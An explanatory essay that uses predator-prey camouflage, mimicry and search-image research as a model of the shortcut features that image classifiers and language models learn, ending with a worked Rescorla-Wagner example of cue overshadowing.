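# Camouflage and mimicry as a model of the shortcut features that learned agents rely on

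## Predators, prey and misleading cues

Camouflage makes an animal hard to find, while a mimic may be easy to find but looks like something a predator would rather avoid, such as a wasp. Both defences work because predators find and judge prey by a few visible properties, so an animal that hides or copies those properties can escape even though it is good to eat. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, learn from examples to classify images, write text or choose actions. They too come to depend on a few properties of their input, some of which become unreliable as soon as the input differs from the training examples. This similarity suggests a way to test trained systems, although differences between the two cases limit how far biology can help.

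### A hoverfly and a cow

Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes but no sting, and the resemblance is often poor. In *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, Chittka and Osorio (2007) point out that, on a closer look, body shape, flight and the pattern itself identify many species as harmless flies. Birds still avoid them. Chittka and Osorio describe work, published by Mostler in 1935, in which inexperienced birds raised in a laboratory at first eagerly attacked bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and their mimics. The birds then learned to reject such insects, and after meeting a wasp they refused even fairly crude mimics.

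Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network trained to name the animal in a photograph can identify most cows by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that seemed to recognise cows well but failed when the cow stood somewhere else, such as on a beach.

A *cue* is any perceptible property that an observer uses to decide what something is or how to respond to it. An *observer* is whatever does the detecting or judging, such as a bird, a person, a neural network or an AI agent. A *core feature* is the property that determines the right answer, such as the cow's body or the wasp's sting. A *shortcut feature* is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but does not determine it, so it can fail elsewhere. Grass is a shortcut feature for recognizing cows and, by extension, stripes are one for recognizing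 wasps. A *learned agent* is a system that has learned through training how to choose actions, such as a language model that uses tools or browses the web. Most well-known examples of shortcut features come from image classifiers, which choose only labels.

Machine learning researchers also use the word "spurious" for much the same thing. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe a spurious feature as one that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, show that whether a network relies on core or shortcut features depends on how easily it can extract each one as well as on how reliable each one is.

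A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows why ordinary testing does not catch shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have solved the task: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the rule the researchers intended.

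Geirhos and colleagues describe a higher-stakes example, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

Geirhos and colleagues draw the parallel with animals, using laboratory rats as their example. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, but rats have crude colour vision at best, and they were in fact smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues cite the story as a personal communication, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. However, comparative psychologists have long had a name for the problem, "unintended cue learning".

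Calling a hoverfly's stripes a shortcut feature, like the grass a network uses to recognize a cow, extends the term to a different situation. The cow is visible in the photograph, so the network could have used it. A wasp's sting is usually out of sight when a bird has to decide whether to attack, so the bird must rely on an outward sign or risk being stung. Its reliance on stripes may be a sensible policy with a known drawback, while the network's reliance on grass looks more like a mistake.

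### The ways prey hide and deceive

Biologists distinguish several defences by their effect on the observer. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* (Galloway, Green and colleagues, 2020) gives working definitions of the main types of camouflage.

In *background matching*, an animal resembles the colours and patterns of its surroundings. The peppered moth is the classic example. The defence fails when the animal moves to a different background, and even with a perfect match, a predator can still find the outline of the body.

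Disruptive coloration obscures an animal's outline. Contrasting markings cross the edge of the body and break it up, or create false edges that are easier to see than the true one. Young shore crabs in visually busy rock pools show more of it than those on plain mudflats, which rely on matching the mud. Disruptive coloration can coexist with bright warning colours. *Warning coloration can be disruptive* reports an experiment in which great tits searched an aviary for paper versions of the wood tiger moth. The bright patches reached the edge of the wing on some moths and stopped short of it on others, to isolate the effect of edge contact on concealment.

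*Distractive markings* draw an observer's attention away from features that would reveal the animal. A small white spot in the middle of a mottled brown moth's wing would do this if a bird looked at the spot and overlooked the wing's edge.

*Masquerade* is resemblance to an object of no interest, such as a leaf or a stone. Some caterpillars look like twigs, and *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) describes a test of how this protects them. Experimenters put the caterpillars on a blank background, where chicks could easily see them. Chicks that had encountered twigs before approached more slowly and handled the caterpillars more cautiously than chicks that had not. The protection therefore came from what the chicks had learned about twigs, not from the caterpillars blending into the background.

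Hoverflies are protected by *Batesian mimicry*, in which a harmless species benefits from resembling a defended one, called the *model species*. In *Müllerian mimicry*, both species have a defence. The common wasp and the solitary wasp *Argogorytes mystaceus* can both sting and have black and yellow warning colours, so a bird that learns from one has a reason to avoid the other. A Müllerian mimic's appearance accurately signals danger, so a bird that generalises from it makes no error.

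How well a Batesian mimic works depends on the predator. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, printed insects at graded steps between a fly and a wasp. Great tits learned to tell the wasp from every mimic, including those three quarters of the way to a wasp. Praying mantises treated a halfway insect much as they treated the wasp. The insects were alike in both tests, but the predator and, unavoidably, the training method differed. The great tits' success also means that a bird that leaves a hoverfly alone may still be able to tell it from a wasp.

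### Misses and misclassifications

Prey exploit two kinds of error: an observer may fail to find them (a *miss*), or find them and take them for something else (a *misclassification*). Background matching and disruptive coloration mainly cause misses, and Batesian mimicry causes misclassifications. Rubin and Kawahara place the boundary at the moment an observer separates an object from its background, with camouflage in the narrow sense, or crypsis, preventing that step and other kinds of deception starting after it.

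Galloway and colleagues list masquerade as a type of camouflage, although it makes a predator misclassify its prey rather than fail to detect it. The two errors can be hard to tell apart in practice. A cuttlefish can change its skin to resemble a rock, and Galloway and colleagues note that it is difficult to show whether a predator sees one more rock or no separate object at all. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A predator that misses prey needs a better way of searching, but one that misclassifies prey has already found it and will not be helped by looking harder at the same cue.

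Machines make both errors. Finding objects that blend into their surroundings is a recognised problem in computer vision, and Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) review its datasets and methods in *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond*. In *Testing the equivalency of human "predators" and deep neural networks*, Arias, Behrendt and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and six network designs detected artificial moths on tree trunks. Moths with larger transparent areas in their wings were harder to detect for the people and for four of the six designs, so a finding about one network design may not hold for another.

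The clearest misclassification is of moths as owls. Moths of the genus *Automeris* have large eyespots on their hindwings, with rings and a central glint. Skojec, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species*, trained small networks to tell photographs of the moths' wings from photographs of owls' faces. The most complex network labelled 60% of the moth images as owls. With the imperial moth, which has no eyespots, the networks reached a median accuracy of 87.5%. Maps of the image regions behind the confusion highlighted the rings and glint on the moths, and the eyes and beaks on the owls.

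These networks had only two labels to choose from, so random guessing would have got half the moths right. They did worse than that on the moths, even after training on the task. A larger network might well separate the two easily. Skojec and colleagues present their networks only as a measure of visual similarity at an early stage of seeing, not as a model of a predator's decisions. Researchers still disagree about whether real birds mistake the spots for eyes or are merely startled by strong contrast, and there are field experiments supporting each view.

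Missing an animal and misclassifying it are harder to tell apart in some machines. An object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds, can miss an animal by drawing no box. An image classifier always returns a label, so when it fails to detect a cow on a beach and returns "beach", the miss looks like a misclassification. *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization (2022)* deliberately merges the two errors, treating camouflage as whatever lowers the probability that an observer classifies the animal as prey or predator. This is convenient for the mathematics but discards information that would help someone repair a system.

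### The trained system as a predator

The comparison with camouflage and mimicry suggests treating a trained system as a predator, asking which cues it uses, and building inputs that hide or copy those cues. If the system fails when a cue is hidden but the object is still present, it was relying on the cue. If it responds to the cue when the object is absent, a mimic could exploit it. The cow on the beach is an example of hiding a cue. Geirhos and colleagues also mention an example of copying one, in which a network labelled a green hillside with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". Neither test began as a camouflage experiment, and the biological interpretation is only a suggestion.

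Hiding a cue and copying a misleading one can give different answers about which cue an observer relies on. In an influential earlier experiment, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks tended to go by texture and people by shape, and the standard account became that networks are biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that the texture also filled the background, which gave it an unfair advantage, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which favoured shape. They suppressed one cue at a time instead. ResNet50, a widely used image network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into small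 tiles and shuffling them. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% and a version of ResNet50 with more modern training kept 62%. An observer can evidently follow one cue when two conflict and still need the other more.

Backgrounds are a better-supported example, with a qualification. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of scene. The accuracy of CLIP, a network that matches images to text, fell by an average of 23.78 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may come from the editing itself. On ordinary photographs, however, they traced only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background and 46.6% to confusion between look-alike classes. Both findings can be true because the background in an ordinary photograph usually agrees with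 the object, so relying on it does little harm until the object is moved to a different scene. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes newer models that may still rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

Mimicry in prey evolves without intent. Flies that looked slightly more like wasps survived slightly more often, and the likeness built up over generations. A person who attacks a network may have a goal, and can study the target and change tactics in an afternoon. Many network failures, such as failing to recognize a cow on a beach, involve neither natural selection nor an attacker.

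The other difference is that a bird keeps learning. The great tits in Taylor and colleagues' experiment improved for about ten days after the mimics appeared. Learning can also harm the species being mimicked. In the experiments in *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, birds that had learned to avoid ants were more likely to attack them after a day of meeting edible spiders that resemble the ants. Successful mimicry therefore weakens the avoidance that protects the mimic. A deployed network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed until its developer retrains it, so a deception that works once can keep working until then.

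The biological and machine-learning literatures have mostly developed separately. Biologists have used neural networks mainly as tools. *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*, for example, uses them because there are too many possible colours and patterns to test each one on live observers. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed less from biology, although *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools (2021)* cites eyespots and partial mimicry as an inspiration for images that deceive networks. Studies that give a predator and a trained system the same task are still rare. Arias and colleagues did this with people standing in for the predators.

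## How search images form, and how camouflage defeats them

A bird that has just found several moths of one kind often gets better at finding the next. Biologists attribute this to a *search image*, a temporary focus on the features of a recently found prey type. This focus helps the bird detect that type faster, but can make it slower to detect others. How well an animal is hidden therefore depends both on how closely it matches its background and on what the predator has recently found.

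### From pine woods to projected slides

In 1890 the British zoologist Edward Poulton noted that looking for one type of prey is easier than looking for several at once. Luuk Tinbergen, a Dutch ornithologist, developed a similar theory in a 1960 study. He recorded which insects small birds in pine woods brought to their nestlings, and compared them with the numbers of each insect in the trees. The birds took fewer of an insect than chance would predict while it was scarce, and more once it became common (Kamil and Bond, 2001, *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology*).

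Tinbergen reasoned that finding the same prey several times in a row activates a representation of it in the bird's nervous system, and the bird then searches for the features in that representation. Birds are more likely to find a common insect repeatedly, so they start searching for it and overlook rare ones. This produces *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's survival depends on how common it is, and may help explain why so many camouflaged species come in several colour forms.

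The field data fitted the theory but did not prove it, because a bird can catch the same kind of prey many times in a row for other reasons. Kamil and Bond (2006), in *Selective Attention, Priming, and Foraging Behavior*, describe great tits that hunted mainly in oak foliage early in the breeding season, then in blackthorn, hawthorn and ash, and finally in vegetation on the ground. Each place had its own insects. A bird that keeps returning to the most profitable place will bring home a run of one kind of prey, then a run of another, even if it has not become better at detecting either.

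Croze trained carrion crows to look for painted seashells with food underneath, and laid out 27 shells a day among the pebbles on a beach. The crows found more when all the shells were the same colour than when there were three colours. Croze also expected that on three-colour days the crows would take shells of one colour in longer runs than chance would produce, but they did not. He could not control the order in which a crow came across the shells, and search-image theory is about the effect of that order.

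Pietrewicz and Kamil solved the problem in the 1970s with slides. Kamil had attended a seminar about pigeons that learned to peck at photographs containing trees, and he realised he could replace the trees with moths and the pigeons with blue jays, which eat moths. He and Pietrewicz photographed dead underwing moths on tree trunks, along with the same trunks without moths, and showed the pictures one at a time to hand-raised jays. A jay that pecked at a picture with a moth got a piece of mealworm. If it pecked at a picture without one, it had to wait 30 seconds for the next picture. It could also give up on a picture by pecking a separate key, which brought the next one after two seconds. As in the wild, a jay that gave up didn't find out whether it had missed a moth.

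The crucial part of each session was a block of 16 pictures, eight of which showed moths. In some blocks, all eight moths belonged to one species. In others, four moths from each of two species appeared in random order. The jays got better at detecting moths over a run of one species, but not when the two species were mixed.

This comparison is decisive because the two kinds of block differ only in the order of the prey. The birds, the share of empty pictures and the rewards are the same, and the birds already know both moths. Warming up, growing tired or getting used to the apparatus should affect both kinds of block alike. Several early researchers used a simpler design, in which they gave a predator one type of prey for a while and then offered it that type alongside a new one. The predator usually takes the familiar type, but it may have seen both and preferred the one it knew. The jays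 pecked at pictures of moths and ate mealworm, so a growing taste for one species of moth could not explain their success.

*Hunting for cryptic prey*, a thesis on wild birds, strictly defines a search image as a change in a predator's ability to perceive prey that is both camouflaged and already familiar. This definition excludes having a preference, having a favourite hunting place or first learning about a new insect.

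Bond and Kamil (1999), in *Searching image in blue jays*, repeated the comparison with six jays and three types of digital moth, on computer-generated backgrounds that made the moths harder or easier to see. Accuracy rose by an average of 19.8% over a run of one type and 4.3% over a mixture. They also tested the other half of the theory, that focusing on one prey makes a predator worse at finding another. They ended each block with a short test on one type of moth, and compared the jays' accuracy after a run of a different type with their accuracy after a mixture. The jays were less accurate after the run if the new moth was harder to see than the old one, but equally accurate if it was easier to see.

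### Slower searching, learning and forgetting

The best-known rival explanation, proposed by Guilford and Dawkins in 1987, is that predators adjust how fast they search. They can search quickly for conspicuous prey but need to look slowly and carefully for well-hidden prey. A bird that keeps meeting well-hidden moths would slow down and find more of them, without focusing on any particular feature.

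Kamil and Bond reject this idea in their 2006 review as "wholly without merit". They cite experiments in which detection improved during a run without a change in search speed, and others that found separate effects of speed and of search images. They also argue that adjusting speed would not produce Tinbergen's pattern, in which birds take disproportionately few rare insects and disproportionately many common ones. Langley altered pictures of two types of grain until they were equally hard to see, and found that priming pigeons with either type still made them worse at finding the other. Both types required the same search pace, so a change of pace explains this result poorly.

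Search speed does not explain why runs of one prey type help a predator, but it may contribute to the drop in performance when the predator switches to another type. A predator that searches quickly should do badly when it switches from easy to hard prey and suffer little when it switches the other way, and Bond and Kamil found this pattern in their jays. A run of easy finds might teach a bird to give up sooner on each picture. Bond and Kamil checked whether the jays spent less time on pictures without prey after a run, and found that they didn't. But the jays seemed to dislike pecking the key that ended a search, which distorted the measure, and Bond and Kamil concluded that their data allowed no proper test.

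Ordinary learning is a second rival explanation. A predator new to a type of prey has to learn what distinguishes it from the background, and that knowledge lasts. Researchers can separate this learning from a search image by training the observer on every type first, then comparing runs of a single type with mixed sequences. Without the runs, the two are hard to tell apart. *Defeating Crypsis* reports that people who searched for several kinds of camouflaged target in mixed order improved on all of them. Improvement on one type did not come at the expense of the others, so the paper questions whether "search image" is the right name for the change.

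In an experiment that Kamil and Bond describe, pigeons that had just been searching for one type of grain were biased towards it, but the bias disappeared if the researchers inserted a three-minute delay. The pigeons presumably still knew what the grain looked like, so this result also suggests that the bias did not come from lasting knowledge.

That result raises another possibility, which Plaisted proposed in the 1990s. The same prey reappears sooner in a run than in a mixture, so the bird has less time to forget it, and this alone could explain the difference between the two. Bond and Kamil checked this by sorting their trials according to the time since the jay had last found the same moth. Longer gaps, up to three minutes, did not make the jays less accurate, and if anything they responded faster. Cink later inserted pauses of 0, 20 or 60 seconds between the eighth and ninth moths of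 a run, and these did not reduce accuracy either. The focus therefore seems to last for at least a minute, although the pigeon result suggests that it may not last for three. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different species doing different tasks.

Short-term attention remains the best explanation of the improvement. On this account, a bird can process only so much at once, so concentrating on one set of features leaves less capacity for others. But the effect is less dependable than it appeared in the original experiment. Belik, working in Kamil and Bond's laboratory, taught jays that certain signals predicted which digital moth would come next, and the signals made them more accurate. She then combined signals and runs in a single experiment, and this time the jays did better only when they had both.

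### Disruptive targets and the cost of switching

Most research on camouflage has measured how well it hides an animal from an observer who has never seen it. Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens (2018), in *Camouflage strategies interfere differently with observer search images*, tested how well it works as observers gain experience. They recruited 360 people to find triangular targets against photographs of tree bark on a touchscreen. The targets had patterns taken from the bark. The markings on background-matching targets stayed clear of the edge, while those on disruptive targets crossed it. Distractive targets had a high-contrast mark inside the outline. No two targets were identical, so players could not memorise one.

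Each person saw 64 pictures, for 23,040 presentations in all, and saw only two of the three kinds of camouflage. The training phase, the first 32 pictures, mixed the two kinds so that neither appeared more than twice in a row. In the search image phase, some people then saw 16 targets of one kind while a control group continued with the mixture. In the test phase, everyone saw 16 targets of a single kind, which for some meant switching to the other kind.

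People generally found targets faster in the second phase than in training, even if they kept seeing a mixture of targets. The exceptions were the two groups that then saw a run of disruptive targets. The group trained on disruptive and background-matching targets did not improve significantly, and the group trained on disruptive and distractive targets got slower. Troscianko and colleagues conclude that disruptive coloration prevents observers from forming a search image. They suggest that it removes information about edges and shape that observers could otherwise learn to look for.

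The slowing is probably less dramatic than it sounds, because the training times combined disruptive and distractive targets. People who moved from this mixture to disruptive targets alone no longer saw the easier half, so their average time could have risen even if they were as skilled as before. It is plausible that disruptive targets resist practice, but comparing times for those targets in training and in the later run would give better evidence.

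The test phase avoids this difficulty because it compares people who were all looking for the same kind of target. Those who switched from distractive to disruptive targets took longer than those who had been finding disruptive targets all along (*p* = 0.027). None of the other switches slowed people significantly. Troscianko and colleagues think this is probably due to *overshadowing*, in which a more salient cue reduces what an observer learns about other cues present. People who could rely on a bright or dark spot would have learned little about outlines, and the disruptive targets then had no spot and little visible outline.

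It is less certain that the distractive run did any harm. People who had seen a mixture of distractive and disruptive targets in the second phase should not have had a search image for either, yet they did no better on the final disruptive targets than people who came from the distractive run. Troscianko and colleagues use this as evidence against the search-speed explanation, which they think would have made the mixture group quicker. But the result also casts doubt on the idea that a distractive search image interferes with finding disruptive targets. In the experiment with jays, interference meant doing worse after a run than after a mixture, and these people did not. The apparent harm may come partly from having had less recent practice with disruptive targets.

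The distractive marks gave the targets no protection beyond background matching, and people got better at finding the targets that had them. A mark meant to distract seems to become a useful cue to the animal's location after repeated encounters, although the experiment cannot show whether people used the mark itself or the higher contrast it gave the whole target.

### A search for shore crabs

*Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation* (Troscianko, Nokelainen and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of real animals instead of bark-patterned triangles. The animals were shore crabs, which vary greatly in colour and pattern even within one rock pool. In its online game, each player searched 24 pictures of rock pools for one crab at a time. After each picture there was an 80% chance that the next would contain the same crab at a new angle and in a new place, so the same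 crab appeared in runs of about five pictures. The game produced 1,751 plays and 40,354 captures.

Ten people who knew nothing about crabs had sorted the photographs into categories, which gave the researchers six types, or *morphs*: black, green, pale, spotted, mottled and disruptive. When the game switched to a new crab, the average capture time rose by 13% (from 2,723 to 3,086 milliseconds) if the new crab was of the same morph, and by 28% (from 2,648 to 3,396 milliseconds) if it was of a different one.

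Players also got faster at finding the same crab as it came up again, and some kinds of camouflage became less effective with experience. Among crabs that a player had not met before, those that best matched the colour of their background typically survived 42% longer than those that matched it worst. For crabs the player had already met, the advantage was 33%. The advantage of strong edge disruption in colour, as opposed to brightness, fell similarly, from 41% to 32%.

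These improvements show that a run helped, but the game did not separate attention from learning as carefully as the experiments with jays did. It had no training phase to familiarise players with the crabs and no group that saw only mixtures. By the fifth encounter with one crab, a player had both learned what it looked like and had a chance to focus on it.

How hard it was for players to switch from one crab morph to another did not depend on how alike the two looked. Pale and disruptive crabs were consistently harder to switch to than green or black ones, whichever morph the player had seen before. This was surprising because, if a search image transfers to similar prey, switching between fairly similar morphs, such as black, green and spotted crabs, should be easier than switching between very different ones.

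Troscianko and colleagues suggest that some patterns hide the features that an observer needs to form a search image, such as the shape of the body. A search image for a pale or disruptive crab would then take longer to form, however closely the crab resembled the previous one. The way they measured the delay from switching may also have contributed. They subtracted the capture time for the previous crab from that for the new one, so a crab that is simply hard to see would appear to cause a long delay after almost any other crab. The average delay was smaller for switches within a morph, which shows that similarity does matter, but seemingly less than how hard the new pattern is to see or to learn.

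Being rare is therefore not enough to protect a crab. Troscianko and colleagues calculate that in a population of mostly green or black crabs, a pale crab would be safest and a spotted one most at risk, though both would be rare.

Experiments with human players can show that natural variation in pattern disrupts visual search, and can use far more subjects than any aviary could hold, but they can't show how much protection a particular morph gets from a gull. Birds probably have four types of colour receptor to our three, while the fish that eat shore crabs mostly have two or three and cuttlefish have one. The photographs for the game excluded ultraviolet light, which many birds can see. The players knew that every picture contained exactly one crab, so they always had a reason to keep looking, whereas a real bird might leave after a glance. Troscianko and colleagues expect differences of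 a few hundred milliseconds on a screen to be much larger on a shore, where predators search a wider area from greater distances. They point out that people and other predators have given very similar results in earlier camouflage experiments, including those on search images. Recent experience affected both the jays and the players, but nobody has tested the ranking of the crab morphs on birds.

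### How predators get around camouflage

Besides focusing on the kind of prey they have just found, predators can improve their chances in other ways, which Galloway and colleagues divide into sharper senses, additional senses and changes in behaviour. Experience can also help against masquerade, since a predator can learn to tell a caterpillar from the twig it resembles if the two differ in size.

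A predator that changes how it hunts can find prey that careful looking would miss. An animal's camouflage usually works best from certain angles and in certain light. In one experiment, observers found prey faster and more accurately when it was turned as little as 15 degrees from the orientation that hid it best. A bird that approaches from below or from the side may therefore see a shape that was invisible from above. A predator that moves its head can also judge depth, because near and far objects shift by different amounts. Predators could also hunt when the light does not suit their prey's shading, or concentrate on plain backgrounds, where hiding is harder.

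The most direct way to find camouflaged prey is to make it move. Painted redstarts, small American birds with bold black, white and red plumage, spread their wings and tail and swing their bodies as they forage, which startles insects into leaving the surfaces that conceal them. In work cited by Galloway and colleagues, 81% of camouflaged prey fled, compared with 90% of species with warning colours.

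Much of this list is inferred from the fact that movement and certain viewing angles weaken camouflage. Galloway and colleagues say that few experiments have tested whether predators exploit these weaknesses, or whether the relevant senses and habits evolved for that purpose.

### Recent context as a possible search image

A search image comes and goes within minutes, while the bird's lasting knowledge of its prey stays the same. A network with fixed weights could have something similar only if something else about it changed from one input to the next. An ordinary image classifier keeps nothing from the previous picture, so the order of the pictures cannot affect its answers. It may have lasting preferences for some cues over others, but it cannot form a search image.

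A language model is a better candidate because it works from a *context*, the text and sometimes images that it has received or produced so far in a session. With the same weights, it can answer the same question differently if the context is different. It can even learn a new task from a few examples in the context, which researchers call in-context learning. An AI agent that browses the web builds up a long context of pages and actions. If a series of similar items in that context acted like a run of one moth, the agent would become better at spotting more items of that kind and more likely to overlook others.

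The comparison with birds only suggests this parallel. *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior* (Lomas and Tsotsos, 1992) connected search images with machine vision, but long before language models existed. Recent experiments on language models do show that the order and repetition of items in a context can matter a great deal.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave language models examples of a task and varied either the choice of examples or only their order. Reordering the same examples changed performance about as much as replacing them with different ones. This held for open models of various sizes and for GPT-5. The experiment did not compare runs of one kind of example with mixtures.

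An experiment in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) came closer to that comparison. The context contained examples of two simple tasks and of a third task that combined them, either all shuffled or grouped by task in one of three orders. Accuracy differed drastically among these four arrangements in both models tested, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small and old by current standards. The researchers regarded the effect as a nuisance and shuffled the examples in their other experiments. However, the models had to combine two skills rather than find something hidden.

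A search image depends on what the observer found most recently, and some models also give recent items extra weight. *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical problems with images, moved an example that had the same answer as the question to different places in the list of examples, and found a bias towards the end of the list. But language models can also favour the beginning. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained networks to recall lists of items. A network that produced its output step by step from what came before recalled the start of the list almost perfectly, whereas one that could read the whole list in both directions showed no such preference. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) presents a proof that a preference for early items is unavoidable in language models in which each word can draw only on the words before it. Search image theory has no equivalent effect, and no one has shown that the first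 moth a jay finds in a day has any special influence on its search an hour later.

A run also involves repetition. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) describes language models as at least as susceptible as people to *priming*, in which meeting a word makes the same or a related word easier to process afterwards. In *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), models classified words as living or nonliving, and some words appeared four times. By the fourth time, all seven base models, which were trained only to predict text, favoured the right answer much more strongly than at first. The effect was mostly weaker in models further trained to follow instructions, and two of these performed worse with repetition.

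The researchers also varied how many other words came between two appearances of the same word. This made no difference to the base models. In five of the eight instruction-following models, the benefit of repetition shrank as the number of intervening words grew, and the effect remained after a correction for multiple tests. Those five look more like the jays, which needed to meet the same moth species several times in a row. The resemblance is loose, since the models saw the same word again and gave the same answer, while a predator has to find a new animal in a new place.

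According to *When More Becomes Less* (2026), repeating a word makes a model more likely to produce it immediately afterwards, but can make the model less likely to produce it one clause later. An experiment on search images in language models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on where in the model's output the researchers looked for the effect.

Only one of these studies measured detection, and its task was quite different from finding an object. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect anything and, if so, name it. Priming the model with the concept improved naming much more than detection. In the Qwen model, correct naming rose from 2.2–12.0%, depending on the layer, to 10.9–26.7% across most layers, while detection rose from 19.0–36.6% to 23.4–43.0%.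 In birds, a search image mainly improves detection. If the same imbalance appeared with hidden objects, a run would help a model name what it had found more than it would help it avoid missing things.

None of these experiments tested whether a run of similar targets makes a model better at finding another one. Search image theory predicts that a model that can process images will be better at finding a ninth moth of one species after finding eight of them than after a mixed series, without reporting more moths in empty pictures. It should also be worse at finding a different, better-hidden species than after the mixed series.

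The second part of the prediction is more doubtful. Interference in birds makes sense if their attention is limited, so that focusing on one prey leaves less for others. A language model can draw on all the earlier items in its context at once, so examples of one moth need not displace what the context contains about another. This is consistent with the finding that base models benefited equally from a repeated word no matter how many other words came in between. A run of one moth might then help a model as lasting practice helps a bird, without making it worse at detecting the next target.

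## Why predators learn some cues and neglect others

A search image fades within minutes, but a bird can remember for weeks which prey taste bad. In *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory*, great tits learned to tell palatable from unpalatable prey that differed in both colour and pattern. After four weeks without practice, birds tested on colour alone chose as well as those tested on the full signal, but birds tested on pattern alone did worse. The groups had done equally well the day after training, so the pattern group were not simply poorer learners. The birds relied mainly on colour, even though they had all seen both cues throughout training.

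Colour probably overshadowed the pattern, meaning that the birds learned less about the pattern because colour was the more salient cue. A cue's *salience* is how readily an observer notices it and learns about it. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* describes the classic demonstration of overshadowing, in which an animal experiences a tone and a flash together, followed by a shock, and often ends up reacting more strongly to one cue than to the other.

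Overshadowing could explain why so many hoverflies look only roughly like wasps. If birds learn mostly about a wasp's colour, a fly that already has the colour gains little from a more wasp-like shape. Chittka and Osorio considered a simpler explanation, that predators are born avoiding anything stripy. Such biases exist, but they are usually weak and experience easily overrides them.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

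In 1972 the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a formula for how much an animal learns from each experience. It assumes that an animal learns only when the outcome differs from what it expected, and that all the cues present contribute to the expectation. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, review the rule and the evidence for and against it. For a single cue, *i*, it is:

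Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ × *β* × (*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *V*ᵢ is the strength of the cue, or how strongly it leads the animal to expect the outcome, and Δ*V*ᵢ is the change in it after one experience. The cue's salience is *α*ᵢ. The learning rate, *β*, depends on the outcome and on the animal's motivation. The outcome is *λ*, which in this example is 1 for a bad taste and 0 for a good one. Σ*V* is the summed strength of all the cues present, so the bracket measures how far the outcome differs from what the animal expected.

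Suppose a bad-tasting insect has a colour with salience 0.3, and a pattern and a shape with salience 0.1 each. Let *β* be 1 and let the strengths start at zero. The first insect's taste is a complete surprise, so the bracket equals 1 and the strengths rise to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The bird now half expects a bad taste, so the second insect adds only half as much, bringing the strengths to 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15. The surprise halves with each insect, and the strengths approach 0.6 for colour and 0.2 each for pattern and shape. These limits add up to 1, at which point the bird fully expects the bad taste and learning stops.

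Each cue's final share is its salience divided by the total salience. A mimic that copies only the colour therefore gets 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the avoidance, while one that copies only the pattern gets 20%. Pattern has a smaller share even though it predicts the bad taste as well as colour does. If the bird learned about each cue separately, all three would eventually reach a strength of 1, although colour would pass 0.9 after 7 insects and pattern or shape only after 22. When the cues occur together, colour quickly makes the bad taste predictable, which leaves little surprise to drive learning about the others.

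### Harmless prey of the same colour

The strengths change if the bird also meets harmless prey that share only the colour. Suppose for now that these prey have no other cue the bird can learn. At the first one, the bird expects a bad taste with strength 0.6 and gets a good one, so colour falls to 0.42. The next bad-tasting insect is slightly worse than expected, which raises colour to only 0.474 and pattern and shape to 0.218 each. As the bird keeps meeting both kinds of prey, colour falls to 0, and pattern and shape rise to 0.5 each. Colour then no longer affects what the bird expects, although it is still three times as salient as either pattern or shape.

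Real harmless prey have patterns and shapes of their own. If these also have a salience of 0.1 each, the bird learns them as signs of safety, with negative strengths that offset the warning from the colour. Colour then settles at 0.375, the bad-tasting insect's pattern and shape at 0.3125 each, and the harmless prey's pattern and shape at −0.1875 each. The bird predicts every meal correctly, but the strongest single warning is still the colour, which both kinds of prey share.

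| What the bird meets | Colour | Pattern | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-tasting prey with only one of the cues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad-tasting prey with all three cues | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad-tasting prey with all three cues, and harmless prey with the colour and no other cue | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
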